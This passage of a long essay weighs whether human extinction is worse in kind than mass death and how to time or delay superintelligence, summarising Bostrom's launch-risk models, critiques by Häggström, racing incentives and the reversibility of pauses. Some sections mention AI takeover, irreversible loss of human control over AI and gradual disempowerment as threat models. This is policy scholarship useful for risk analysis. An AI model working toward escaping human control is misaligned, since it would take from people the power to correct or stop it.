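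But people have often been equally sure of things that were wrong. Many educated Europeans in 1700 thought slavery was natural, and they might have protected it if they could have made their laws unchangeable. A permanent ban on AI could likewise entrench a mistaken present opinion. One safeguard is to make a commitment very hard to change while leaving some way to correct it. The Basic Law, for example, provides that it will lapse when the German people freely adopt a new constitution, although lawyers disagree about whether its protected principles would also bind the new one.

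## Whether human extinction differs in kind from mass death

Extinction cannot be reversed, whereas people might escape even from a regime that looked permanent. Many philosophers think this makes extinction far worse than any disaster with survivors, even one that kills almost everyone. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit compares three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people would rank them in that order, from best to worst. Parfit asks which difference is greater, the one between peace and the first war or the one between the two wars.

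Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. In a world of eight billion, the first war would kill 7.92 billion people and the second would kill 80 million more. If only deaths count, the difference between peace and the first war is 99 times as large as the difference between the two wars. Parfit expected most people to think the first difference was greater, but he thought the second was very much greater. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old, and the Earth may stay habitable for another billion years, so the 80 million survivors of the first war could have descendants for far longer than humanity has existed so far.

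Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, separates the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. On what Torres calls an equivalence view, extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths involved in going extinct. On a further-loss view, humanity's absence afterwards is also bad. Torres holds an equivalence view and associates it with the claim that extinction differs from other disasters in degree, while associating further-loss views with the claim that it differs in kind.

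Extinction differs in kind from mass death only if it causes a loss that no number of deaths could cause as long as some people survived and recovered. Showing that extinction causes losses beyond the deaths themselves is not enough, because some of those losses also occur on a smaller scale in disasters with survivors, and for them the difference is one of degree.

### What people say when asked

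Schubert, Caviola and Faber tested Parfit's prediction in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019). They replaced his nuclear war with a "catastrophe" and lowered the death toll in the middle outcome from 99% to 80% so that recovery would seem more plausible. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third.

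The researchers also randomly gave some participants one of four other versions of the question. In the first, the victims were zebras. In the second, the catastrophe made people sterile without killing them. In the third, the researchers reminded participants that survivors could recover and have a long future. In the fourth, as long as some people survived, humanity went on to live for a very long time without war, crime or depression. The table gives the share who thought the second gap was larger.

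| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | – |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | – |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

In samples of 1,251, 855 and 196 people, most people initially judged the difference between no catastrophe and one that kills most of humanity to be greater than the difference between that catastrophe and extinction, as Parfit predicted. Schubert and colleagues also recruited 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. Among those in this group who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst, 86% thought the second difference was greater when asked without further information, and 95% did when told that the future would be very good if humanity survived.

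The researchers conclude that people concentrate on the victims and neglect what would happen later. The zebra and sterility results support the claim about victims, although the American result for sterility was not statistically significant. The reminder result supports the claim about neglecting the future, but some participants may have taken the reminder as a hint about the right answer. The version with a very good future changes the outcomes being compared, so even someone who had already thought carefully about the long term might answer it differently. It is better evidence that people care how good the future would be than that they had made a mistake before.

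The percentages also leave out everyone who ranked the outcomes in some other way, which was about a third of the Oxford students who saw the plain question. Including them lowers the share of those students who thought the second gap was larger from 37% to 24%.

The team ran the American and Oxford surveys to replicate the British one. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, studied the subject again but didn't repeat Parfit's question. In two American samples and one Chinese sample, 66% to 70% of people said extinction within a century would be bad, 7% to 9% said it would be good, and the rest said neither. Participants thought a painful extinction would be worse than a painless one, but on average they considered both bad. The loss of all human progress was among the reasons they endorsed most strongly,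 so it seems unlikely that most people care only about the deaths.

Americans don't seem to treat extinction as overwhelmingly important. The typical American thought it had a 5% chance of happening this century, but would make it society's top priority only if the chance were at least 30%. In a separate experiment, asking people first about a risk to a city of one million reduced the chance they required from 20% to 9.5%, but made no difference to how they ranked extinction against problems such as healthcare and homelessness. These answers depend too much on how the question is asked to settle whether the gap between peace and the death of nearly everyone is larger than the gap between the death of nearly everyone and extinction.

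### Lives that would never begin

Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, points out that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly. Extinction seems to matter because nobody would outlive those who die. The first explanation he surveys is the number of good lives it would prevent. Beard and Kaczmarek (2020), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, describe this as the most common argument among people who want to make preventing extinction a global priority. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who thought people should maximise total happiness, wrote that a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

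Suppose 800 billion people would live after the present generation, and an early death and a good life that never begins each count as one lost life. If the survivors of Parfit's first war were certain to recover fully, that war would result in 7.92 billion lost lives. The second war would add 80 million deaths and the loss of all 800 billion future lives, so the second gap would be about 100 times the first. If the survivors had only a 90% chance of recovering, the first gap would grow to about 88 billion expected lost lives and the second would shrink to about 720 billion, or about eight times the first.

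The main objection is that extinction deprives nobody of these lives, because people who are never conceived lose nothing, whereas a woman who dies in the war loses the years she would have had. The philosopher Jan Narveson therefore thinks people have no duty to keep humanity going if they all freely choose to have no children. Many others accept the procreation asymmetry, the view that adding a miserable life makes the world worse but adding a happy one does not make it better.

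*Against Conditional Beneficence* replies that a person's flourishing can be a reason to favour a world, just as their suffering can be a reason to oppose it, even if they do not exist yet. This is a strong reply to anyone who ignores happy future lives because they are merely possible, since miserable future lives are merely possible too. But it is less persuasive against someone who thinks suffering matters more than happiness.

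Mogensen shows that the asymmetry doesn't imply that extinction would be better, even though it may seem to count the misery of some future people and ignore the happiness of the others. In one of his examples, Afryea lives alone with a welfare of 5. The asymmetry implies that it would be no worse if Beom-seok also existed, with a life barely worth living at 1. It would be better than this if both had a welfare of 4, since that is more equal and the total is higher. So the outcome where both have 4 is no worse than the one where Afryea lives alone, although she is worse off. Adding a good life can offset a loss, and many good lives might likewise offset a few miserable ones.

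If the asymmetry holds, adding good lives can also cancel out gains. Suppose Afryea would have a welfare of 5 if she lived alone, and 6 if Beom-seok also existed with a welfare of 1. It would be better for both to have 5 than for her to have 6 and him 1. But the asymmetry implies that both having 5 is no better than Afryea living alone with 5, so the outcome in which she has 6 and he has 1 is no better than that either. The same reasoning makes it hard for someone who accepts the asymmetry to say that survival is better than extinction, even if they think survival has some other value.

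### How much future is there to lose?

Someone who does count future lives still has to estimate how long humanity would otherwise last. David Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward*, uses a model from Toby Ord in which every century of human existence has the same value *v* and carries the same risk *r* of extinction. A century counts only if humanity survives it. The expected value of the future is then:

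v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

If the risk of extinction is 20% a century, the expected value of the future is 4*v*, where *v* is the value of one century. If the risk is 0.1%, the expected value is 999*v*. The level of risk therefore greatly affects Parfit's comparison. Suppose the 99% war would make the next two centuries worthless, after which humanity would recover completely. With a 0.1% risk, the gap between peace and the 99% war is about 2*v*, and the gap between the 99% war and extinction is about 997*v*. With a 20% risk, the gaps are 1.44*v* and 2.56*v*, so the second is less than twice as large as the first.

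Now suppose people can reduce this century's risk by a fraction *f* without affecting later risks. Thorstad shows that the gain is only *fv*, whatever the initial risk, so even eliminating this century's risk gains only *v*. Halving a 20% risk raises the chance of surviving the century by 10 percentage points, and survival is worth 5*v* (this century plus the four that people can expect afterwards), so the gain is 0.5*v*. Halving a 2% risk raises the chance of survival by only 1 percentage point, but survival is then worth 50*v*, so the gain is the same.

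In this model, reducing the risk of extinction by a given fraction is equally valuable whether the risk is high or low, although many people assume it is more valuable when the risk is high. A higher risk leaves more to prevent but less to save, and the two effects cancel exactly. A reduction of one percentage point is less valuable when the risk is higher, worth 0.05*v* when the risk is 20% and 0.5*v* when it is 2%.

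Thorstad also considers a future in which the value of each century grows with the square of its number. Cutting this century's risk by 10% is then worth 4.5*v* if the risk is 20%, but nearly 50,000*v* if it is 0.2%. If the centuries did not improve, cutting a 20% risk by 10% in every century forever would be worth at most five-ninths of *v*. *The Paradox of Doom* finds a related effect on behaviour. In its model, a higher risk of extinction always makes people more impatient, whereas they can partly make up for their own mortality by having children.

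The best reply is that the risk may not be constant. According to the "time of perils" hypothesis, which Thorstad traces to the astronomer Carl Sagan, humanity has acquired the power to destroy itself before learning to control it, and will be much safer if it survives the next few centuries. Suppose the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% per century after that. The future is then worth about 641*v*, and a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth about 16*v*, instead of the 0.1*v* it is worth if the risk is constant. This result depends on the danger passing soon. If the perilous period lasts twenty centuries, the same cut is worth only about 0.4*v*.

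Thorstad thinks there is little evidence for this hypothesis, but it can matter even to people who doubt it. If they give the two-century version a 10% chance and otherwise expect a constant 20% risk, the cut is still worth about 1.7*v*, or 17 times as much as in the simple model. His result is therefore most useful against people who call extinction both very likely and astronomically bad without explaining why the danger would fall.

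### The value of humanity itself

Some philosophers think extinction would destroy something valuable besides individual lives. Johann Frick argues in *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017) that humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake, as a great work of art or a natural wonder might be. Someone who values tigers in this way wants the species to survive but need not want as many tigers as possible. Similarly, Frick's view can explain why extinction would be bad without implying that people should have more children. His view is a version of the earlier concern about irreplaceable goods.

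In *Why prevent human extinction?*, Fanciullo (2024) objects that humanity's value will conflict with the welfare of its members. Nearly everyone agrees that extinction would be better than an endless future in which every life is miserable. Fanciullo imagines a future in which every life is slightly worse than no life at all, then changes these lives one by one into lives barely worth living. Frick has to identify the point in this series at which survival becomes better than extinction.

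Suppose a future contains 1,000 lives, each worth +1 or −1, and humanity's survival adds 100. A future with 460 good lives and 540 bad ones has a total welfare of −80, but the added value makes it better than extinction. Those 540 people might reasonably ask why they should suffer for humanity's sake. Frick could reply that survival adds value only when total welfare is positive. But then improving a single life from −1 to +1, so that there are 501 good lives instead of 500, would raise the value of the future from 0 to 102.

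This is a serious problem for a fixed bonus with a sharp cut-off, but Frick could let humanity's value grow gradually as people's lives improve. His claim that humanity should survive in a flourishing state suggests something like this. Fanciullo's preferred view, which counts only welfare, also involves an uncomfortable trade-off, because it requires some people to live bad lives as long as enough others live good ones.

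It is also unclear what has to survive. Finneron-Burns notes in *‘Humanity’* that most people use the word to mean more than all living humans. They seem to mean something like a corporate body that is independent of its members. Computer-based minds with human memories and culture could perhaps preserve reasoning, art and moral choice, but not the biological species. Frick has to say what must survive before anyone can tell which futures would count as extinction.

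### People who need successors

Samuel Scheffler's *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) gives a reason to distinguish extinction from mass death that depends on people who are already alive. He asks readers to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan but an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. He thinks many people would lose interest in much of what they do. There would be little point in starting research into a cure for cancer, for example, if nobody would be alive to use it. In a passage quoted in Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*, he concludes that, in a specific sense, people's own survival matters less to them than humanity's.

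This reason applies only if people know what is coming. If Parfit's second war killed everyone without warning, nobody would have time to lose interest. People also already know that humanity will end some day, and most carry on with their work. Scheffler's prediction about how people would react is plausible for a disaster in the near future, but he has no experiment to support it. Some people might care more about friendship or music if they knew there was little time left.

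Even if he is right, the harm to people now alive is limited to what they could lose in one lifetime. The philosopher Toby Handfield thinks the main reasons to prolong the species are of this kind, because they come from the attachments and projects of its last few generations. He expects impartial reasons eventually to favour ending humanity, which would conflict, perhaps tragically, with those attachments and projects. In a later book, Scheffler adds that people have reasons independent of their attachments to continue the chain of generations, which is closer to Frick's view.

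### Projects that nobody finishes

Jonathan Knutzen's *Unfinished Business* develops another explanation, based on a suggestion by the philosopher Jonathan Bennett. Humanity has important projects that take many generations, and extinction would leave them incomplete. One of Torres's examples is building a complete scientific theory of the universe. The loss of such projects gives a reason to regret extinction even if creating more happy people has no value in itself.

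But an unfinished project does not always give people a reason to continue it. For example, no one needs to finish the medieval alchemists' attempt to turn lead into gold. Some worthwhile projects, such as music, have no natural end. If humanity did complete all its projects, this argument would give it no further reason to survive. Mass death can also end projects for good. If a war killed everyone who could read a certain script, historians might never finish translating its texts, even if humanity recovered.

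Fanciullo discusses a related argument by Kaczmarek and Beard. They argue that letting humanity die out would wrong the many people who made great sacrifices for future generations, by making those sacrifices pointless. This is hard to accept in full, because many of the sacrifices have already succeeded. The people who died to end slavery in one country helped several generations of its inhabitants, and extinction next year would not change that. The argument works better for sacrifices that have not yet helped anyone.

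### Doubts that extinction would be worse

In *On Becoming Extinct* (2002), James Lenman questions whether it matters when humanity dies out. He points out that extinction will happen eventually and finds no convincing impersonal reason to prefer a later date. People may care about their own children and grandchildren, but that gives each generation its own reason to avoid extinction, not an impersonal reason to delay it.

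Lenman's argument may seem to imply that it doesn't matter whether someone dies at 20 or at 80, since everyone dies eventually. He can answer that the 20-year-old loses sixty years of life, while a species has no life of its own to lose. This is a fair answer, but it depends on denying that more good lives would make the world better. Anyone who thinks they would has a reason to prefer that extinction come later.

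Elizabeth Finneron-Burns reaches a similar conclusion from Scanlon's contractualism. In *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?* (2017), she considers four possible reasons why extinction would be wrong: the loss of future people, the loss of civilisation and rational life, the pain and early deaths of existing people, and the distress of knowing that humanity will end. She argues that only the last two can make it wrong to cause or allow extinction, because people who never exist cannot reject a principle and civilisation is not a person. According to Torres, she accepts that extinction would not be wrong if it had no involuntary bad effects on anyone alive.

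Under contractualism, a person who dies in the second of Parfit's wars has no stronger complaint than a person who dies in the first. Since complaints are not combined across people, the additional 80 million deaths do not make the strongest objection any stronger. This seems wrong as a comparison of how bad the two wars would be, but contractualism is a theory of what people owe one another. Its supporters can therefore agree that the second war is much worse and still deny that it wrongs anyone more gravely.

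Roger Crisp doubts that extinction would be bad at all. In *Would extinction be so bad?* (2021), he imagines an asteroid that will wipe out life on Earth unless people deflect it. If they do, the future will contain a great deal of happiness, but some people will suffer extreme agony. Crisp thinks it reasonable to believe that no amount of happiness could make up for an hour of torture, in which case it might be better to let the asteroid hit. He claims only that people should think harder about whether this is true.

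If one hour of torture outweighs any amount of happiness, a million good centuries containing a single such hour would be worse than no future at all. That is very hard to believe, and people accept tiny risks of agony whenever they drive to the beach. Crisp could reply that drivers take that risk for their own benefit, while the tortured person does not benefit from anyone else's happiness. His argument is strongest against those who have assumed that future lives will be good.

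Mogensen also discusses philosophers who think human extinction might be desirable because of how humans treat animals. He notes that a virus that killed only humans would leave most animals alive, so human extinction would not end suffering. None of these arguments shows that anyone may kill people who want to live. According to Torres, most people who would welcome humanity's absence still think the suffering and early deaths involved in going extinct would be bad.

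### Does survival keep the choice open?

If nobody knows whether the future will be good, humanity may have a reason to survive long enough to find out. Survivors could correct their mistakes, and could still stop having children if they concluded that humanity should end, but extinction cannot be reversed. This looks like the port authority's reason for not building on the marsh, since waiting keeps both options open.

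Suppose there is a 60% chance of a good future worth 100 and a 40% chance of a bad one worth −200, with extinction worth 0. If people could do nothing about a bad future, survival would be worth −20 on average. If they could always recognise a bad future and end it before it did any harm, survival would be worth 60. If the chance that they could do so is *s*, survival is worth −20 + 80*s*, which is better than extinction when *s* is above 25%.

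*The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* objects that the people in the worst futures are the least likely to end or improve them. A society that could reflect carefully and act together for moral reasons would probably not have become so terrible. Settlers around distant stars might be unable to coordinate, and people living under lock-in or after an AI takeover would have lost the power to choose.

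In the example, the value of survival depends on which bad futures people could end, as well as how many. Suppose half of the bad futures are mild, at −50, and half are terrible, at −350. If people had a 50% chance of ending each bad future, survival would be worth 20. If they could end all the mild ones but none of the terrible ones, they would still end half of the bad futures, but survival would be worth −10.

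This objection is convincing against the claim that survival is safe because people can always change their minds, but it does not show that being able to do so has no value. The essay quotes the researcher Lukas Gloor, who doubts the argument but accepts that it makes preventing extinction quite a bit more important, partly because later generations will know more. People can also correct mistakes without ending humanity, as they did when they abolished slavery. The essay recommends putting some effort into improving the future if humanity survives, not increasing the risk of extinction. That effort would also make later corrections more likely.

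### Kind or degree

Counting future lives makes extinction enormously worse than mass death, but the difference is still one of degree. If a disaster halved every later generation, 400 billion of the 800 billion future people would never live. This loss would be half as large as in extinction, even though humanity survived. The loss of option value also differs only in degree, and a correct estimate of the future's value already includes it. The loss of unfinished projects differs mostly in degree, because any large disaster ends some of them.

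Frick's view implies that extinction differs in kind from mass death, because humanity still exists as long as a few people survive and recover, however many others have died. Scheffler's view implies the same, because even a small surviving population can provide successors for everyone, but his view applies only when people see extinction coming.

If we add up only the harm to existing people, Parfit's two wars differ slightly in degree. Under Finneron-Burns's contractualism, comparing the strongest complaints shows no difference between the wars, and Lenman finds no impersonal reason to mind humanity ending earlier. If Crisp's worry is correct, the second war could have the better long-run result even though it kills more people.

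Extinction can differ in kind from mass death without being much worse. An official who accepted only Scheffler's reason might think extinction unlike any other disaster and still spend more on preventing a slightly likelier war that would kill half of humanity. An official who counted every future life, and expected a long and safe future, would see only a difference of degree but might spend almost the whole budget on preventing extinction.

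## When both building and delaying advanced AI are irreversible

Nobody gains from the wars in Parfit's comparison, so the only question is how bad they would be. Advanced AI is harder to judge because it might kill everyone but might also save people who would otherwise die. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI could cure most major diseases, delaying it would put many more families in that position.

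About 170,000 people die every day. Death is as final for each of them as extinction would be for humanity, and a cure that comes too late cannot compensate them. The port authority could safely wait for the biologists because the marsh stayed the same while it waited. But people may die while waiting for safer AI, so delay can also cause irreversible harm.

### Surgery or Russian roulette?

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks when people should launch superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses humans at almost every intellectual task. He compares the choice to that of a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The operation might kill the patient at once, but without it they can expect to live only a few more months. Bostrom prefers this analogy to other writers' comparison with Russian roulette, because someone who declines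 to play that game is safe.

The simplest version of the argument compares launching now with never launching. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom assumes that a successful launch would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when:

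(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any *x* below about 97%. The limit depends heavily on how much longer people would live and how much they value the extra years. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. For someone who valued 1,400 years only twice as much as 40, it would be 50%. Bostrom accepts that few people would take a coin toss that doubled their remaining life on heads and killed them on tails.

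People can also launch later, after making the AI safer. In Bostrom's timing model, each person has a constant 2.5% yearly risk of death (one in 40) until the launch, while safety research reduces the launch risk by a fixed percentage every year. For an initial launch risk of 50%, the formula gives these results:

| Yearly fall in launch risk | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
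| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

Delays should be longest when research reduces the risk at a moderate pace. If research is slow, waiting achieves too little to be worth the deaths that occur in the meantime, and if it is fast, a short wait is enough. The exception is when the risk is extreme and research hardly reduces it. In the model, the best choice is then never to launch.

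Bostrom then makes the model more realistic. People who care less about the distant future should usually prefer a later launch, because most of the extra years of life it could bring are centuries away. But if life after the launch would be much better as well as longer, they have a reason to prefer an earlier one. People who dislike gambling with their lifespan should prefer to wait somewhat longer. Those who are old, ill or poor have less to lose, and many of them cannot wait long, so giving extra weight to the worst off favours an earlier launch.

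Safety research may also speed up once developers have the finished system to study. Bostrom therefore often finds it best to develop the system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it fully, a policy summed up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Tests during the pause would help developers decide whether to deploy. In the model, a system with a 10% risk of catastrophe has a 90% chance of passing each test, and one with a 20% risk has an 80% chance. The tests are therefore good at exposing terrible systems but poor at distinguishing fairly dangerous ones from safer ones.

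In all these results, Bostrom counts only people alive today, leaving future generations for later work. He says the analysis does not support any particular policy on its own.

### Killing 97% so that 3% can live longer

Bostrom adds in a footnote that the launch risk could also stand for the share of humanity that the launch is expected to kill. One critic responded online with an equivalent offer, in which 3% of people would have their lives extended to 1,400 years and the other 97% would be killed now. Average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42, so the rule favours accepting the offer even though it would kill about 7.8 billion people. The critic added that a 97% chance of killing everyone is even worse if future generations matter at all, because the offer would leave 240 million survivors who could have descendants.

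Bostrom replied that the rule shows only whether a launch raises life expectancy, not whether the risk is acceptable. He also suggested that actively killing people may differ morally from letting technology advance, and that the offer would leave some people with vastly longer lives than others, even if everyone had the same chance beforehand.

The first reply is fair, but the timing model still has the problem. If a 50% launch risk fell by 5% a year, the launch would come after about nine years under that model, with a 32% risk remaining. Accepting the equivalent offer would kill about 2.5 billion people. The second reply is weak because launching a system that might kill everyone is also a human act. The appeal to equality is weak too, since a failed launch would treat people equally only in that it would kill them all.

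Häggström (2026), in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that most people care what happens to humanity after them, as well as wanting a long and pleasant life for themselves and others now alive. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. Bostrom considers people's concern for their families but thinks it roughly cancels out, because grandparents who want a delay for their grandchildren's sake have grandchildren who want an earlier launch for their grandparents' sake. That reply does not cover concern for people not yet born.

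Häggström also criticises Bostrom for ignoring consent. A heart patient chooses the operation and risks only their own life, whereas a launch would risk everyone's life, whether or not they agreed. Requiring every person's consent would amount to a ban, so Häggström asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. This would still impose the risk on a large minority. A majority vote to wait would also impose the delay on a minority, including some dying people who would gladly take the risk. But the case for asking first is stronger for a launch than for a delay, because nobody could reconsider a launch that had killed everyone, while people who voted to wait could vote again the next year.

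Bostrom answered similar complaints online, saying that he does not endorse the person-affecting view as a complete theory but thinks it may be part of a better one. He also points out that his earlier papers considered only the impersonal view. It is reasonable to study one view at a time, as long as nobody mistakes the result for advice.

### Whose loss counts as final?

A simpler model allows a direct comparison between the two views. Suppose the launch risk starts at p0 and falls continuously at rate *g*, so that after *t* years it is:

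p = p0 × e^(−gt)

Until the launch, there is also a background hazard *m* of dying from something else. The chance of surviving both the wait and the launch is then:

e^(−mt) × (1 − p0 × e^(−gt))

Waiting a little longer reduces the launch risk at a rate of *gp*. It also adds background risk at a rate of *m*, but this matters only if the launch would have succeeded, so the cost of waiting is m(1 − p). People should wait as long as *gp* is greater than m(1 − p), and launch when the two are equal, which happens when:

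p = m/(m + g)

A 2021 model by Binder, which Bostrom summarises, describes the same trade-off between the dangers of waiting and the danger of launching.

Suppose the launch risk starts at 20% and *g* is 0.25 a year. For a person alive today, *m* is 0.025 on Bostrom's assumptions, so the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to 9.1%, after about three years. For humanity, *m* is the yearly chance of extinction from other causes. If we assume this is 0.001, about 14 times Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' upper bound for natural dangers, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to 0.4%, after about 16 years. The table shows the chance of surviving both the wait and the launch.

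| Launch date | A person alive today | Humanity |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 80% | 80% |
| After 3.2 years | 84% | 91% |
| After 15.7 years | 67% | 98% |

Extinction is final in both columns, and the technology and launch risk are the same. The columns differ because a person who dies during the wait loses everything, while humanity survives that person's death. Extinction would also prevent any future generations, so someone who values those lives should give more weight to the last column.

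Small changes in what people care about can greatly change how long they would be willing to wait. Someone who would give up a tenth of their own best chance, accepting about 76% instead of 84%, could wait between ten and eleven years, which would lower the launch risk from 9.1% to 1.4%. The delay of about three years is therefore best only for people who would sacrifice almost nothing for later generations.

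The best delay also depends on how many people die during the wait. A constant hazard of 2.5% a year would mean about 200 million deaths a year in a population of eight billion, but about 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year. The average person has 40 years left, but most deaths among people alive today will come late in that period. If we use the present death rate of about 0.8% a year, the best delay for people alive today is between seven and eight years. This correction is rough because their death rate will rise as they age, but it suggests that Bostrom's model overstates the harm of a short wait.

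A discovery that makes AI safer may lead people to launch it earlier. If safety researchers found a way to reduce the initial risk from 20% to 15%, people who cared only about those now alive would launch about a year sooner, at the same 9.1% risk. The discovery would save lives by shortening the wait but would not make the launch safer.

In some models, people can stop running a dangerous AI. Bostrom describes a 2024 model by the economist Charles Jones in which AI speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction, and a planner decides how long to run it. That decision depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. The planner will tolerate a much greater total risk if AI also reduces ordinary deaths. This fits the earlier finding from Growiec and Prettner, whose planner was offered faster growth instead of longer life and accepted only a 0.28% risk.

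### How quickly does safety research work?

The rate *g* at which research reduces the danger matters as much as whose loss counts. If *g* were 0.05 instead of 0.25, people concerned only with those now alive should launch immediately, despite the 20% risk, because waiting would achieve too little. A planner for humanity should wait 46 years instead of 16, so slower research widens the disagreement between them.

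Nobody has measured how productive safety research is. Gan asks what a regulator can promise without knowing this, when the catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. One promise is to keep the monthly hazard of that loss below a ceiling. The other is that no advance will arrive more than a year late, because a longer delay might let a rival take the lead.

In Gan's example, the most capable model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows if nobody did any safety research. Getting below the ceiling means halving the danger almost six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months if the company uses all its computing power for safety, so the work takes at least 17 months. Development takes 18 months at full speed and may be delayed by up to 12, so 30 months are available. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as the example assumes, no rule can both keep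 the danger below the ceiling and limit the delay to 12 months.

One way to keep both is to do the safety research first and then repeat the original development schedule. The company's computing power quadruples every year, so by starting a year late, it can follow that schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use much of the rest for more safety research. This policy is sure to work only if research is at least about 21% more productive than the minimum any rule would need. At that level, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services.

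These figures rely on the judgements of the AI Futures Project, which proposed the ceiling. Even an 8% chance of permanently losing control would be terrible. The finding that a limit on danger can conflict with a limit on delay is more dependable. A government that promises both needs some evidence about how well safety research works, so it has good reason to pay for that evidence before deciding how long to wait.

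### Racing towards a shared disaster

Even if everyone agreed on the best launch date, competitors might not wait for it. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the prospect of a disaster, however severe, would not frighten them into slowing down as long as it would hurt all of them equally.

Suppose two companies can each launch an AI that has an 80% chance of success and a 20% chance of disaster. Success is worth 50 to whichever company launches first and nothing to the other. In a disaster, each company loses 100. A company that launches first can expect to gain 20 (0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 100), and one that lets its rival go first can expect to lose 20, so launching first is better by 40.

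If each company would instead lose 1,000 in a disaster, the expected loss is 160 from launching first and 200 from letting the rival go first, still a difference of 40. The disaster adds the same amount to both expected losses, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. Both companies race to launch, although each would be better off if neither did.

Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of cases in which companies launch despite an expected loss. This region grows as the potential disaster gets worse, because more launches then have an expected loss while the incentive to go first stays the same. The prospect of learning more does not prevent these launches either, because a rival may launch while a company waits for better information.

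This result depends on each company believing that the other will launch anyway. If each would hold back as long as the other did, both could expect 0 instead of a loss of 160. Tan discusses a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which restraint can be stable if the cost of a disaster exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan answers that their model describes the situation before a race begins, and that one is already under way. But competitors can still leave a race if they can check that the others have stopped, so it matters a great deal whether inspectors can detect large training runs.

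One way Tan considers to change the incentives is a penalty that falls only on the company that launches. This penalty does not cancel out, because the company's rival would not have to pay it. Tan thinks it could deter even launches that threaten extinction, because a developer cannot separate that danger from the danger of smaller disasters. But like other liability for disasters, it deters a company only up to the amount the company could pay.

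The other remedy is to share the prize. If the two companies had to divide the 50 equally, neither would gain anything by going first. This looks more promising because it does not rely on anyone paying after a disaster. But somebody would have to make the winner share, which may be difficult if winning gives a company or country as much power as Tan assumes.

Tan also predicts that smaller disasters would not slow the race, because the prize for winning would be unchanged. But governments might respond to such a disaster by changing the rules. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) advises campaigners to be ready to press Congress or the president for a pause after a serious enough incident.

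### Which steps can people undo?

Building and delaying can both cause permanent losses, but some ways of doing either are easier to reverse than others.

| Step | What people could still change | What they could not undo |
|---|---|---|
| A pause by one company | It can resume work at any time | Deaths that earlier AI would have prevented |
| A worldwide ban by treaty | Governments can amend or repeal it, if they keep the power to do so | The same deaths, over a longer period |
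| Releasing a model's weights | The developer can stop releasing newer models | Other people already have copies |
| Depending on AI | People can retrain and take work back while they have the skills and influence | Any influence they have lost for good |

Bostrom considers a pause by the leading company relatively attractive because it would end when a competitor catches up. The company would give up some of its lead to make its system safer, but current leads are only a few months, so the pause would be short. A ban by one government could last longer, but an exemption for national security might push the work into secret military projects.

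A tightly enforced international ban would be the hardest kind of delay to reverse, since no country could continue the research and show the others its benefits. The organisation that enforced it might also become oppressive. Bostrom worries that a temporary pause could become permanent without anyone deciding that it should, because people might prefer to wait a little longer each time the launch date arrived.

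wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, suggests a different reason why a pause could last. Much of the recent progress has come from rapidly growing investment. If a pause frightened investors away, the money might not return, and progress would depend on the slower improvement of computer chips. This is a real cost, but it is a delay and not a permanent loss. Chips would go on improving, people would still know how to build AI, and the field has recovered from earlier slumps in funding.

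A pause can also make later development more dangerous. If chips and algorithms keep improving while companies are not allowed to train new models, the first model after the pause could be a very large advance. Existing models would also stay in use, so a pause would remove only one of the two dangers that Gan distinguishes, the one that comes with new advances.

Releasing weights is much harder to undo than any of these policies. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy and suitable computers can run the model. If a company discovers a dangerous ability in a model it runs itself, it can switch the model off or restrict access, but if it has published the weights, it can only warn people. Waiting has clear option value here, because a company that keeps the weights private for another six months can still publish them later.

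Dependence on AI is easy to reverse at first but may gradually become permanent. A hospital that uses AI to read X-rays can go back to radiologists while it still employs some. If it stops training them, going back could take a decade. Kulveit and colleagues worry about the same problem across a whole society, which they call gradual disempowerment. People could then also lose the political influence they would need to change course. Keeping some people in practice is an inexpensive way to preserve the option of going back.

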